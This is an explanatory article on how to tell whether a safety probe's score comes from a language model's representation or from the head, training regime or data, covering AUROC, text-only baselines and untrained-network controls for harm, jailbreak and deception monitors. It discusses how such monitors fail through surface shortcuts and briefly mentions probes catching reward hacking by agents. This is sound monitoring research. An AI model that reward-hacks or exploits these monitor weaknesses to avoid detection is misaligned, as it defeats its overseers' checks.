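# Separating the Contribution of a Probe or Safety Head from the Underlying Representation

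## What a probe's score is made of

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activity as input. For example, a probe can use the activity that a request triggers inside a chatbot to estimate how likely the request is to be harmful. Researchers judge a probe by its score on examples held out from training. That score depends on the network, the classifier, how the classifier was trained, and the examples, so researchers can't tell from a high score alone which of these is responsible for it.

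Probing began as a research tool. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, probing first flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract information such as grammatical categories or sentence length from a network's internal activity.

AI companies have since begun using probes as monitors, mostly because they cost little to run when the monitored model has already computed the activity they read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The paper's best probes for detecting cyberattack requests did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth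 of the cost. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring system, ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

In one earlier configuration at Anthropic, a separate safety model added about 25% to the cost of running the chatbot. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes as a cheap alternative in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Anthropic's later defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) pairs probes with larger classifiers, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that no attack on that defence drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions in more than 1,700 hours of attempts. Lindsey (2026) gives a reason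 besides cost in *Interpretability team priorities update*: newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that see only text may catch less.

### Activations, backbones and heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using information from other tokens. A layer's output vectors are its activations, and together they form the network's representation of the input at that layer. The network that produces the representation is called the backbone. A head is a small trainable module that turns the representation into a prediction.

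Developers set the backbone's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in two stages. During pretraining, they train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. During fine-tuning, they train it further on narrower material, for example to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Both stages change the activations, so either could be responsible when a probe does well.

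Strictly, a probe is a head trained on a frozen backbone, whose weights stay fixed while the head learns. A safety head is a head that predicts harm, deception or some other safety property. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) use "safety head" differently in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They mean an attention head (a component inside the model that carries information between tokens) whose removal makes the model comply with more harmful queries.

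### Training a linear probe

Suppose a developer wants a detector for harmful requests to a chatbot. The developer collects requests, labels each one 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer, often somewhere in the middle. The usual starting point is then a logistic regression on those activations, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat as the baseline for the whole approach:

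p = σ(w · f(h) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h stands for the activations of all the tokens in the request. Requests differ in length and the probe needs an input of fixed size, so a pooling function f reduces h to a single vector, most simply by averaging over the tokens. The probe multiplies each entry of that vector by a learned weight in w, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function σ converts the total into a probability p between 0 and 1. If each activation vector has 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a typical backbone. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a request lies along it, the higher its probability of harm.

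Training means choosing w and b to minimize the cross-entropy loss. The loss is −ln p for a harmful request and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. A harmful request that gets p = 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total, while one that gets p = 0.1 adds about 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

The developer has to divide the requests before any of this starts. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a study of probes that can move between models, uses a common split of 60% of the examples for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The developer uses the training set to fit w and b, the validation set to make choices such as which layer to read or how high to set the alarm threshold, and the test set to measure the finished detector. The split also applies to routine preparation. If the developer rescales the activations,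 for example, the averages should come from the training examples only.

Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The seed that did best on the test set often scored much better there than the one they kept. Choosing seeds by their test results would have wrongly attributed that improvement to the probe.

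### Other pooling rules and other heads

Averaging over tokens works badly when the harmful part of a request is short. Twenty harmful tokens in a 10,000-token prompt make up only 0.2% of the average. Cunningham and colleagues tried to fix this by changing how they apply the probe but not how they train it. They score every token separately, keep a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and take its highest value. If three tokens in a row score 1 after a long stretch of zeros, the running average climbs to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, however long the prompt is.

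Heads can also be more complex than a single weighted sum. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, passes the activations through one or more layers of simple nonlinear units before computing the score, so it can detect combinations of features that no single direction captures. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, based on that token's activations. Kramár and colleagues built a version that computes attention-weighted averages within sliding windows of ten tokens and takes the highest one, so that a short harmful passage can be enough to trigger a flag.

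A head made from part of the model is even larger. Cunningham and colleagues copied the final layer, retrained the copy to classify requests, and branched it off from the unchanged layers below. Larger heads have more capacity, meaning they can fit more different labellings. This increases the chance that the head is computing something an observer would attribute to the backbone.

### AUROC and the false-positive rate

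Suppose the developer's detector scores 0.95 on the most common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that scores every harmful request above every harmless one gets 1.

Suppose a probe scores nine test requests. The four harmful ones score 0.97, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the five harmless ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Pairing each harmful request with each harmless one gives twenty pairs. The harmful request scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 0.60 and the harmless request scores 0.70. The AUROC is therefore 19/20, or 0.95.

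A working monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises the alarm. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones above it. With a threshold of 0.75, the small detector catches three of the four harmful requests and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 catches the fourth but also raises a false alarm on one in five harmless requests.

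Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the threshold a company would use. Suppose detector A scores 5% of harmless requests above every harmful request, and the rest below every harmful one. Detector B scores 5% of harmful requests below every harmless request, and the rest above every harmless one. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. At a false-positive rate of 1%, detector A catches no harmful requests and detector B catches 95% of them. Even 1% is a high rate for a busy service, since a million harmless requests a day would produce 10,000 false alarms.

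This is why Cunningham and colleagues replaced ordinary AUROC with a version that spaces false-positive rates logarithmically between 0.1% and 10%, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. On that measure, scaled to run from 0 to 1, detector A would score about 0.15 and detector B 0.95. Kramár and colleagues applied the same priority by using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The choice among these measures can change whether an experiment attributes an improvement to the head or the backbone.

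### Four inputs and one change at a time

The score, then, is a function of four inputs:

score = S(R, H, T, D)

R is the representation, which depends on the backbone, the layer and the text the model receives. H is the head, including its pooling rule. T is the training regime: the loss, the number of passes over the data, the seeds, how the developer chose the settings, and whether the backbone stayed frozen. D is the data, both training and test examples, with their labels.

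An arm is one configuration in an experiment, and a contrast is the difference in score between two arms. A contrast supports a conclusion about one input only if the arms match on the other three. For example, S(R₁, H, T, D) − S(R₀, H, T, D) measures what a new backbone contributes. Holding H fixed here means training the same kind of head afresh on each backbone. The old head's weights would normally be useless on the new backbone, because the same position in the activation vector represents different things in the two models.

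An experiment meant to change one input to a probe's score can easily change two. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a suffix probe, which adds a question about biological weapons to the end of each prompt and reads only the last token. This changes the representation as well as the pooling rule, because the added question changes what the backbone computes.

Comparisons between finished products usually change several factors at once. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares four probes with two monitors that read the text of a conversation. One text monitor is a separate language model fine-tuned on the same conversations as the probes, and the other is a ready-made safety model used without further training on the task. The comparison helps in deciding which monitor to run, but it cannot show how much the monitored model's activations contributed, because the fine-tuned monitor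 has its own backbone, head and training regime, and the ready-made one also differs in training data.

For the detector at 0.95, at least seven explanations are open, and several could be partly true together.

| What might account for the 0.95 | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests use different words | A text-only baseline: a classifier given the same text and labels but no activations |
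| Any network of this design, trained or not, passes along enough of its input | An untrained control: the same head on the same architecture with random weights |
| The head is flexible enough to learn the labels with little help from the backbone | A control task: arbitrary labels that a head can solve only by memorising |
| Fine-tuning created a distinction that pretraining had not | The same head on the backbone before and after fine-tuning |
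| The backbone changed while the head was learning | A frozen backbone against a retrained one, or a stop-gradient, which keeps the head's loss from changing the backbone |
| Test requests are near-copies of training requests, or the two classes differ in source, length or format | A split that keeps related requests together, and pairs matched on everything except harm |
| This head happens to suit this backbone | A crossed design: every head on every backbone |

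The last row accounts for interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Contributions therefore need not add up, and a difference measured with one head may shrink or vanish with another.

### What depends on the answer

A developer with a disappointing detector can look for a better head, a better backbone or better data, which cost very different amounts. Kramár and colleagues' results show how a developer could misdiagnose the problem. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on data including attacks hidden in very long prompts. Every probe in the table below read the same model.

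| Head | Long prompts in training | Long-prompt attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | No | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Attention | No | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Attention | Yes | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Attention within sliding windows | No | 3.03% | 2.64% |

Gemini's activations still carry information about harmful content in long prompts, so the misses in the first row don't mean the probe needs a better backbone. Training the same attention head on long prompts nearly eliminated the misses, and a new head trained on the old data did almost as well. Since either change was enough, it makes little sense to ask whether the head or the data was "the" cause of the failure, but training on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

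The training regime mattered much less in this case. Choosing the best of 100 seeds on the validation set lowered the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points across heads, compared with 3.9 points for moving from the averaged linear probe to the best design. That ranking may not carry over to other problems. Kramár and colleagues found that plain attention probes did very well on public datasets where training and test prompts came from the same source, which suggests that much of the newer heads' benefit comes from handling the jump from short prompts to long ones.

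Attribution also matters for scientific claims. A researcher who writes that a model "represents" harm makes a claim about R, but the evidence is usually a score that also depends on H, T and D. The choice of head is a problem even in theory. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) examines which families of probes can count as reading a property of the representation itself, since others may pick up arbitrary features of the coordinates in which a network stores it.

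In other cases the signal is real but can be obtained more easily from another source. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) studies probes that use a model's activations to predict where its next-token predictions will be poor. The confidence of the model's output already provides some of that information. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60% of the raw probe signal on average, and between 44% and 76% in individual models, so only the remainder could justify using the activations.

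More simply, a probe can score well by learning a shortcut in the data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines linear probes meant to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. A probe trained in the standard way flagged ordinary requests as tests when they were laid out like benchmark questions, and missed real tests that were casually worded. The same kind of probe tracked the prompt's purpose instead when it was trained on paired examples that separate purpose from layout. The first probe could have scored well on any test set in which all the tests looked like benchmarks. Layout is also visible in the text, so a classifier with no access to the activations could have learned the same shortcut.

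## Baselines that see only the text

A text-only baseline keeps the probe's requests and labels but replaces the activations, R in the formula score = S(R, H, T, D), with something computed directly from the text. If it scores as well as the probe, the activations weren't needed to get that score on that data. These baselines vary in strength, from word counters to other language models, so the meaning of a tie depends on the baseline.

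### Four ways to build one

The simplest version is a naive Bayes classifier on word counts. The developer counts how often each word occurs in the harmful and the harmless training requests, adds 1 to every count so that an unseen word never gets a probability of zero, and converts the counts into each word's probability within each class. A new request then gets a score that adds up the evidence from its words as if they occurred independently:

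log-odds = ln [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ ln [P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless)]

Suppose each class has 1,000 words of training text and the vocabulary contains 500 words. "Bomb" occurs nine times in the harmful text and never in the harmless text, so its smoothed probabilities are 10/1,500 and 1/1,500. The ratio is 10, which adds 2.30 to the log-odds. "Please" occurs four times in the harmful text and nine times in the harmless text, so its ratio is 0.5, which subtracts 0.69 from the log-odds. If the classes are equally common, a request that contains both words and is otherwise neutral has log-odds of 1.61, or a 0.83 probability of being harmful. The same method works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

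A second version feeds TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) features to a logistic regression. TF-IDF multiplies a word's count in a request by ln(N/n), where N is the number of training requests and n is the number that contain the word. A word found in 10 of 1,000 requests gets a multiplier of 4.61, and a word found in all of them gets 0. Software packages use slightly different formulas, and many developers also include short runs of characters as features to capture misspellings and parts of words. The logistic regression minimizes the same loss as a linear probe, so this baseline is a cleaner comparison than naive Bayes, which changes the head as well as the input.

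The third option is a small trained text classifier. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on the output of a frozen, ready-made sentence encoder (a small network that turns a sentence into one vector). Because such an encoder is itself pretrained, a tie with this baseline shows that a smaller model would do the job, but not that surface wording alone would be enough. The same applies to small safety models fine-tuned on the task.

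Finally, a developer can prompt a language model to label the text, defining the classes and perhaps giving a few examples. To compute an AUROC, the developer needs a graded score, such as the probability the model assigns to the answer "harmful".

Prompted baselines vary widely in accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, asked three models to classify requests from four public datasets as safe or unsafe, and the models got 96.5% to 100% right. Choo and colleagues asked four models what kind of tool use a query called for: whether it needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world. The models got all three answers right on only 54% to 69% of queries, while linear probes on the same models scored 92.5% to 94.8%. However, the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled queries, while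 the prompt contained only four. A prompted baseline may do worse than a probe because it has seen too few labels to learn an unfamiliar classification scheme.

### What has to match the probe

The baseline should use the same training, validation and test requests as the probe, with the same labels. It should also receive all the text that could have influenced the activations. If the probe reads the last token of a chatbot's reply, the baseline should receive the system prompt, the user's message and the reply, because the activations depend on all three.

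Leakage is easy to introduce when building a vocabulary. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) avoids it by choosing the words and computing their TF-IDF weights within each training fold, then applying them unchanged to the held-out documents. In that paper, a 46-feature linguistic profile outperformed 46 word features in all 27 classification settings. The paper warns that its word baseline was deliberately small and that the result doesn't show that lexical information is unimportant. Other studies use between 10,000 and 100,000 text features.

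The number of labels matters just as much. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a TF-IDF classifier for toxic messages scored an AUROC of 0.668 with 25 labels, 0.836 with 500 and 0.904 with about 5,000. Only 7.5% of the messages were toxic, so the set of 500 contained about 38 toxic examples. The paper compares the low-label results with a probe transferred from another model, which scored about 0.95 without any labels for the new model. This comparison favours the probe, which had already been trained on labelled messages on its original model. A TF-IDF classifier trained on those messages would work unchanged for the new model, since the text is the same, so it is fairer to compare 0.95 with the 0.904 that TF-IDF scored with about 5,000 labels.

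The baseline should also be tuned as thoroughly as the probe. If researchers try a probe on 32 layers and keep the one that does best on validation data, they should run a comparable search over the baseline's n-gram lengths and regularization strengths (regularization penalizes large weights to limit overfitting).

### Naive Bayes against probes for malicious requests

Wang and colleagues compared probes for malicious requests with the simplest of these baselines. They combined one of seven sets of harmful prompts, such as AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, with one of four harmless sets. Two harmless sets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain ordinary instructions, and the other two contain factual questions. The probe was a support vector machine, another simple classifier, trained on the last token's final-layer activations in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They used at most 500 prompts from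 each dataset and held out 20% of each combination for testing.

The probes' accuracy was above 0.98 on every combination. Naive Bayes, trained on the same splits using single words and two-word sequences, scored between 0.84 and 1.00, with most combinations above 0.95. On many of these datasets, a word counter nearly matches a probe on a model with billions of weights, although a classifier with 0.95 accuracy still makes at least 2.5 times as many errors as the probes. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so anything that distinguishes one collection from another will help a classifier.

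Wang and colleagues trained the probes to separate Alpaca from one harmful set, but the probes failed on other harmful sets. With Gemma-3-27B and ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful set, accuracy was 99.4% on held-out prompts from the same sources, 1.2% on AdvBench and 0.0% on HarmBench. A likely reason is that the probe learned to separate questions from commands. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench contain mostly commands, so such a probe would call AdvBench harmless.

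AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of prompts that score above the probe's threshold. An accuracy near zero could mean that the probe no longer ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, or that all the scores have dropped but their ranking has not changed much. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) found something close to the second pattern in a different transfer test. Logistic-regression probes that kept their original thresholds missed many harmful requests, yet their AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.89.

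Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classed 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased these rewrites in a different style, the probes correctly classed 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned patterns of phrasing. The experiment supports this, but they also told GPT-4o to choose substitutes that sounded or looked like the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Paraphrasing could have changed these substitutes as well as the phrasing.

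### Taking the telltale words away

If a probe depends on particular words, removing them should lower its performance. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing highly predictive words reduced the AUROC of linear probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models. The paper interprets this as evidence that the probes are sophisticated keyword counters.

An AUROC of 0.10 is too low for a probe that only counts keywords. With no keywords left, such a probe would give every prompt about the same score, and its AUROC would be about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.10 means that a malicious prompt scores higher than a harmless one in only 10% of pairs, so reversing the sign of every score would raise it to 0.90. The probe's scores therefore still separated the two classes very well after the keywords were removed, but in reverse order.

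So the manipulation probably did more than remove information. It may have altered the two classes unequally. Suppose malicious prompts initially score 5 and harmless ones score 1, and each deleted word lowers the score by 1 because broken text looks less like the malicious prompts the probe was trained on. If malicious prompts lose six words each and harmless prompts lose one, the scores become −1 and 0, and every malicious prompt ranks below every harmless one. Researchers can test for this by deleting equal numbers of words from both classes, by deleting random words as a control, and by retraining the probe on the altered text. If the retrained probe does well, the activations still contain usable information about intent.

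Another method leaves each prompt intact and changes which prompts are in the test. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* does this in two ways. Its keyword-holdout test drops every example that contains any of the 50 words most useful to the TF-IDF classifier. Its vocabulary-matched test balances the two classes and selects examples so that both use similar words. The figures below are AUROC for the probes transferred from Qwen-2.5-7B to Qwen-2.5-3B.

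| Target | Classifier | Ordinary test | Keyword holdout | Vocabulary matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | TF-IDF | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| Toxicity | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Sentiment | TF-IDF | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| Sentiment | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| Moderation | TF-IDF | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| Moderation | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |
| Jailbreaking | TF-IDF | 0.982 | undefined | 0.828 |
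| Jailbreaking | Probe | 0.934 | undefined | 0.778 |

The keyword-holdout column is biased against the TF-IDF classifier, because that classifier's weights determined which words to exclude. The vocabulary-matched column is fairer, and its results depend on the target. For toxicity, the probe's lead grows from about 5 points to 15, although the probe's score also falls by 10 points. For sentiment, which often depends on how words combine ("not bad" is praise), the probe keeps a clear lead throughout.

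For jailbreaking, every positive example in the test set contained at least one of the 50 keywords, so the holdout test had no positives and the AUROC was undefined. TF-IDF beat the moved probe on both of the other tests. Even the original probe on Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.974 on the ordinary test, slightly below TF-IDF. This dataset provides no evidence that detecting jailbreaks requires anything beyond vocabulary.

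### Equal scores from different cues

When a classifier that only counts words scores as well as a probe, surface text is enough to reach that score on that dataset, but this doesn't show that the probe uses the same surface text. If harmful requests in a dataset differ from harmless ones in vocabulary, phrasing and intent all at once, three classifiers that each use one of these cues will score about the same. Only data in which these cues don't always occur together can distinguish the classifiers.

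Schwarz's experiment shows this happening. He trained probes on five models to separate harmful AdvBench requests from harmless Alpaca ones, and trained two TF-IDF classifiers on the same requests. On a broad test, the probes scored AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 and the TF-IDF classifiers 0.976 and 0.987. He then applied all of them, unchanged, to 70 pairs of requests. Each pair combined a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic, like deploying malware versus analysing it during an authorized investigation. The TF-IDF classifiers fell to 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than chance. The probes fell only to between 0.701 and 0.860, a much larger lead over the TF-IDF classifiers than on the broad test.

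The probes had learned something that word counts don't capture, but they were far from a reliable test for harmful intent. At their original thresholds, they blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate requests in the pairs, so they still weren't usable as monitors.

Choo and colleagues found a similar pattern on queries with misleading wording. One query states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests checking live inventory, but the answer is already in the query. On the main test, the probes beat the best text baseline by 6.5 to 8.8 percentage points. On 220 misleading queries, the baselines got between 36% and 39% fully right and the probes between 58% and 62%, a lead of about 20 to 24 points over the best baseline. Again the probes lost much accuracy, so they too relied partly on surface cues.

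Conclusions about which cues one probe uses don't always apply to another. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these requests, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words. Schwarz's five probes flagged no more than 1.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, and even his word-based TF-IDF classifier flagged only 4.8%. The two studies used different layers, heads, thresholds and training data, any of which could explain the gap.

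Training data seems to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues found the same weaknesses with three kinds of classifier and concluded that superficial learning is "inherent to the probing paradigm". Schwarz's results are evidence against that general claim. He trained classifiers on the 70 matched pairs, using activations from three of his models and keeping both members of a pair on the same side of each split. They scored 0.980 to 0.995. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs and tested on two other collections of matched pairs scored 0.930 to 0.982.

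The matched pairs were hard for TF-IDF trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, but it scored about 0.955 when Schwarz trained it on the pairs themselves. The pairs therefore contained lexical cues. Pairs that match on topic can still differ systematically in wording, especially when a language model drafted them, as one did here.

### Predicting a safety classifier's mistakes

Baselines that only count words do worse when the easy cases have been filtered out. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained probes on the activations of three safety classifiers to predict when each classifier's verdict would be wrong under a deployer's own policy. A language model applying that policy supplied the labels. If a probe predicted that a verdict was more likely wrong than right, the system reversed it.

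The main measure was the caught share, the fraction of unsafe items wrongly passed by the safety classifier that the system then caught. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes' caught share ranged from 0.291 to 0.806. A TF-IDF control with up to 100,000 features, given the same text as the classifier, ranged from 0.066 to 0.558 and trailed the probe by at least 21.6 percentage points in every combination. One plausible reason for the gap is that the classifier had already blocked most of the items with obvious wording, leaving unsafe items whose wording looks ordinary.

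However, Sandoval and Topcu tuned the probe's regularization strength on held-out data but left the control's at the software's default. The share of errors caught also depends on a fixed threshold, so a classifier that ranks items well but rarely gives a probability of error above one half will catch very few. Tuning the control and comparing AUROCs would show how much of the 21.6 points comes from the activations.

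### What activations add to the text

Comparing a probe's score with a baseline's can't show how much the activations add, because two classifiers with the same score can make different mistakes. A more direct measure is the score of a classifier trained on the text features and the activations together, minus the score of one trained on the text features alone:

increment = S(text features + activations) − S(text features)

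Suppose a keyword filter flags 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, which gives it an AUROC of 0.80. Two probes flag requests at the same rates. Probe A flags exactly the same requests as the filter. Within each class, probe B's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's.

| | AUROC alone | AUROC with the keyword filter | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Probe B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

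Both probes tie with the filter, but only probe B is worth adding to it. With probe B, 64% of harmful requests get two flags, compared with 4% of harmless ones, so the number of flags ranks requests better than either flag alone. If the classes are equally common, adding probe B lowers the average cross-entropy loss from 0.50 to 0.37, but accuracy stays at 80% because the combined classifier does no better than chance when the filter and probe disagree.

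Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *Conditional Probing*. They train one probe on the baseline features and the representation together, and a second on the baseline features with the representation replaced by zeros. The difference in performance estimates how much usable information the representation adds for that family of probes. In their case study, the baseline was a vector for each word that did not change with context. After accounting for it, they found that properties such as part of speech were accessible in deeper layers than earlier comparisons had suggested.

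The restriction to a family of heads is essential. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain facts about a request that the text lacks. If the text determines the label, an ideal text classifier would leave nothing for the activations to add. An increment therefore measures what a simple head can get from the activations but not from a particular set of text features, and it will usually shrink as the baseline improves. The extra usable information can come from the model's processing of words in context. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of emotion recognition with ten emotions to choose from, reports 54.6% accuracy for TF-IDF, which uses word counts, and 54.5% for a probe on the model's initial word vectors, before any processing in context. A probe on layer 11 reached 63.6%.

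A measured increment can be negative even if the activations are informative, because adding thousands of activation values to a small set of text features gives the head more ways to overfit. If the developer uses the baseline's score as a single feature, that score should come from a baseline trained on other examples. Otherwise the baseline will look more reliable in training than it is, and the combined classifier will give it too much weight.

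Schwarz tested whether adding activation-based predictions to text-based ones improved performance on his 70 pairs. Scores fell slightly for all three models, and every confidence interval for the change included zero. This seems at odds with the higher scores his activation classifiers achieved on their own, but 70 pairs are too few to detect small differences. The 95% interval for word-based TF-IDF alone, for example, ran from 0.925 to 0.981.

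*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) proposes a similar measure for monitors that read whole conversations. It compares a black-box monitor, which has no access to the probe, with a white-box monitor, which also gets the probe's reading for each token. The black-to-white performance boost is how much better the white-box monitor does.

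Suppose a language model reviews 100 deceptive replies and 100 honest ones, with a threshold that allows one false alarm. It catches 60 of the deceptive replies from the text alone and 66 when it also gets the probe's readings, a boost of 6 percentage points. If the probe alone catches only 50, comparing it directly with the text-only reviewer would suggest dropping it, despite this boost. Parrack and colleagues describe the boosts from existing deception probes as "weak but encouraging".

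The boost depends on both what the probe detects and how well the monitor uses the readings. A language model that misinterprets a column of numbers could show no boost from an informative probe, while a small classifier trained to combine the two scores might show a clear one.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes caught cases of reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a task by cheating) that language models reading the agent's written reasoning had missed. This suggests that the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes, as probe B and the keyword filter do. How much the probes improve on the text-based monitors would also depend on how many false alarms they add.

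## Probing a network that has learned nothing

A probe that beats a text-only baseline may still not be using anything the network learned, because even an untrained network turns text into thousands of numbers, and a probe can extract a lot of information from them. To measure how much, researchers use an untrained control. They give the same architecture random weights, train the same kind of probe on its activations, and compare the two probes' scores.

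### Running the control

Suppose a developer's harm probe reads layer 15 of a chatbot and has an AUROC of 0.95. The developer creates a copy of the chatbot with random weights, runs the same requests through it with the same tokenizer, saves the activations from layer 15 and pools them in the same way. The developer then trains a new probe on those activations, with the same labels and the same split. The result is a contrast in R alone:

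training gap = S(R_trained, H, T, D) − S(R_random, H, T, D)

If the probe on the random copy scores 0.92, it is 0.03 below the original probe. So 0.42 of the original probe's 0.45 advantage over chance is available without training the backbone.

The control takes little compute because nobody has to train the second network. Holding T fixed takes some care, because an untrained network's activations can be much larger or smaller than a trained network's, and a regularization strength that suits one may make the probe perform poorly on the other. The developer should rescale the activations and tune the probe separately for each network. If a search over layers led to the choice of layer 15, the developer should repeat that search on the untrained network.

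### Why random weights keep the words

A language model begins by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. In an untrained model these vectors are random, but a given token still gets the same one every time. If a request has n tokens and the probe reads the average of their embeddings, its input is

h̄ = (1/n) Σ count(t) · e_t

where e_t is the embedding of token t and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A linear probe with weights w then computes

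w · h̄ = (1/n) Σ count(t) · (w · e_t)

So the probe gives each token a weight, w · e_t, and adds up the weights of the tokens in the request. A logistic regression on word counts does the same thing.

The probe has fewer adjustable numbers than a word counter, perhaps 4,096 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. This restricts the probe less than the difference in size suggests, because long random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other. Suppose "bomb" appears once in a request of 20 different tokens, and every embedding has length 1. The word contributes 1/20, or 0.05, to the average embedding's component along the "bomb" direction. The other 19 tokens together add random noise of about 0.003, so the signal from "bomb" is about 15 times as large as the noise.

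Later layers don't necessarily erase this information. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the original embedding remains part of the sum. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason. If an activation is a sum of a few feature vectors plus noise, multiplying it by a random matrix gives another sum of the same few features, each with a new vector. In the paper's toy example, this structure also appeared to survive a small random network with a nonlinear step.

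They also ran a control that shows why consistent embeddings matter. They gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so "bomb" had a different embedding each time it appeared. Their score for how well a language model could describe the features in the activations fell to near chance, while models with random weights but consistent embeddings scored much higher.

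But random embeddings don't encode meaning. A trained model tends to place "bomb" and "explosive" near each other, while a random one treats them like any other two words. A probe on a random network that learns to flag "bomb" therefore learns nothing about "explosive". Such a probe should do well when training and test examples share the words that indicate the label, and badly when they don't or when the label depends on how words combine.

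### Which weights to randomize

Researchers can randomize all of a network or only part of it, depending on what they want to know.

| What is random | What remains from training | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Nothing | Are the architecture and the text enough to produce the score? |
| All layers above the embeddings | The embeddings | Do those layers add anything to the embeddings? |
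| All weights, with each matrix's mean and variance matched to the trained one | The typical size of the weights | Does the score depend on how training arranged the weights, or only on how large it made them? |
| One layer | Everything else | Does the score depend on what that layer learned? |
| Nothing, but the network comes from an early checkpoint | Whatever it had learned by then | When during training did the score reach its level? |

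The third row matters because training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement. Heap and colleagues compared several of these variants on Pythia, a family of open models whose weights are public from both before and after training. On several measures, models with matched random weights resembled the trained models more closely than models with the original starting weights did. A researcher who used only the starting weights could mistake an effect of weight size for learned content.

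*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the trained embeddings and final normalization step, draws the weight matrices between them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and treats σ as a variable. A common default is σ = 0.02. When σ is close to zero, the random layers add almost nothing and the embeddings pass through nearly unchanged, but when it is large, the random additions can swamp them. A control that keeps the embeddings can therefore look strong or weak depending on σ.

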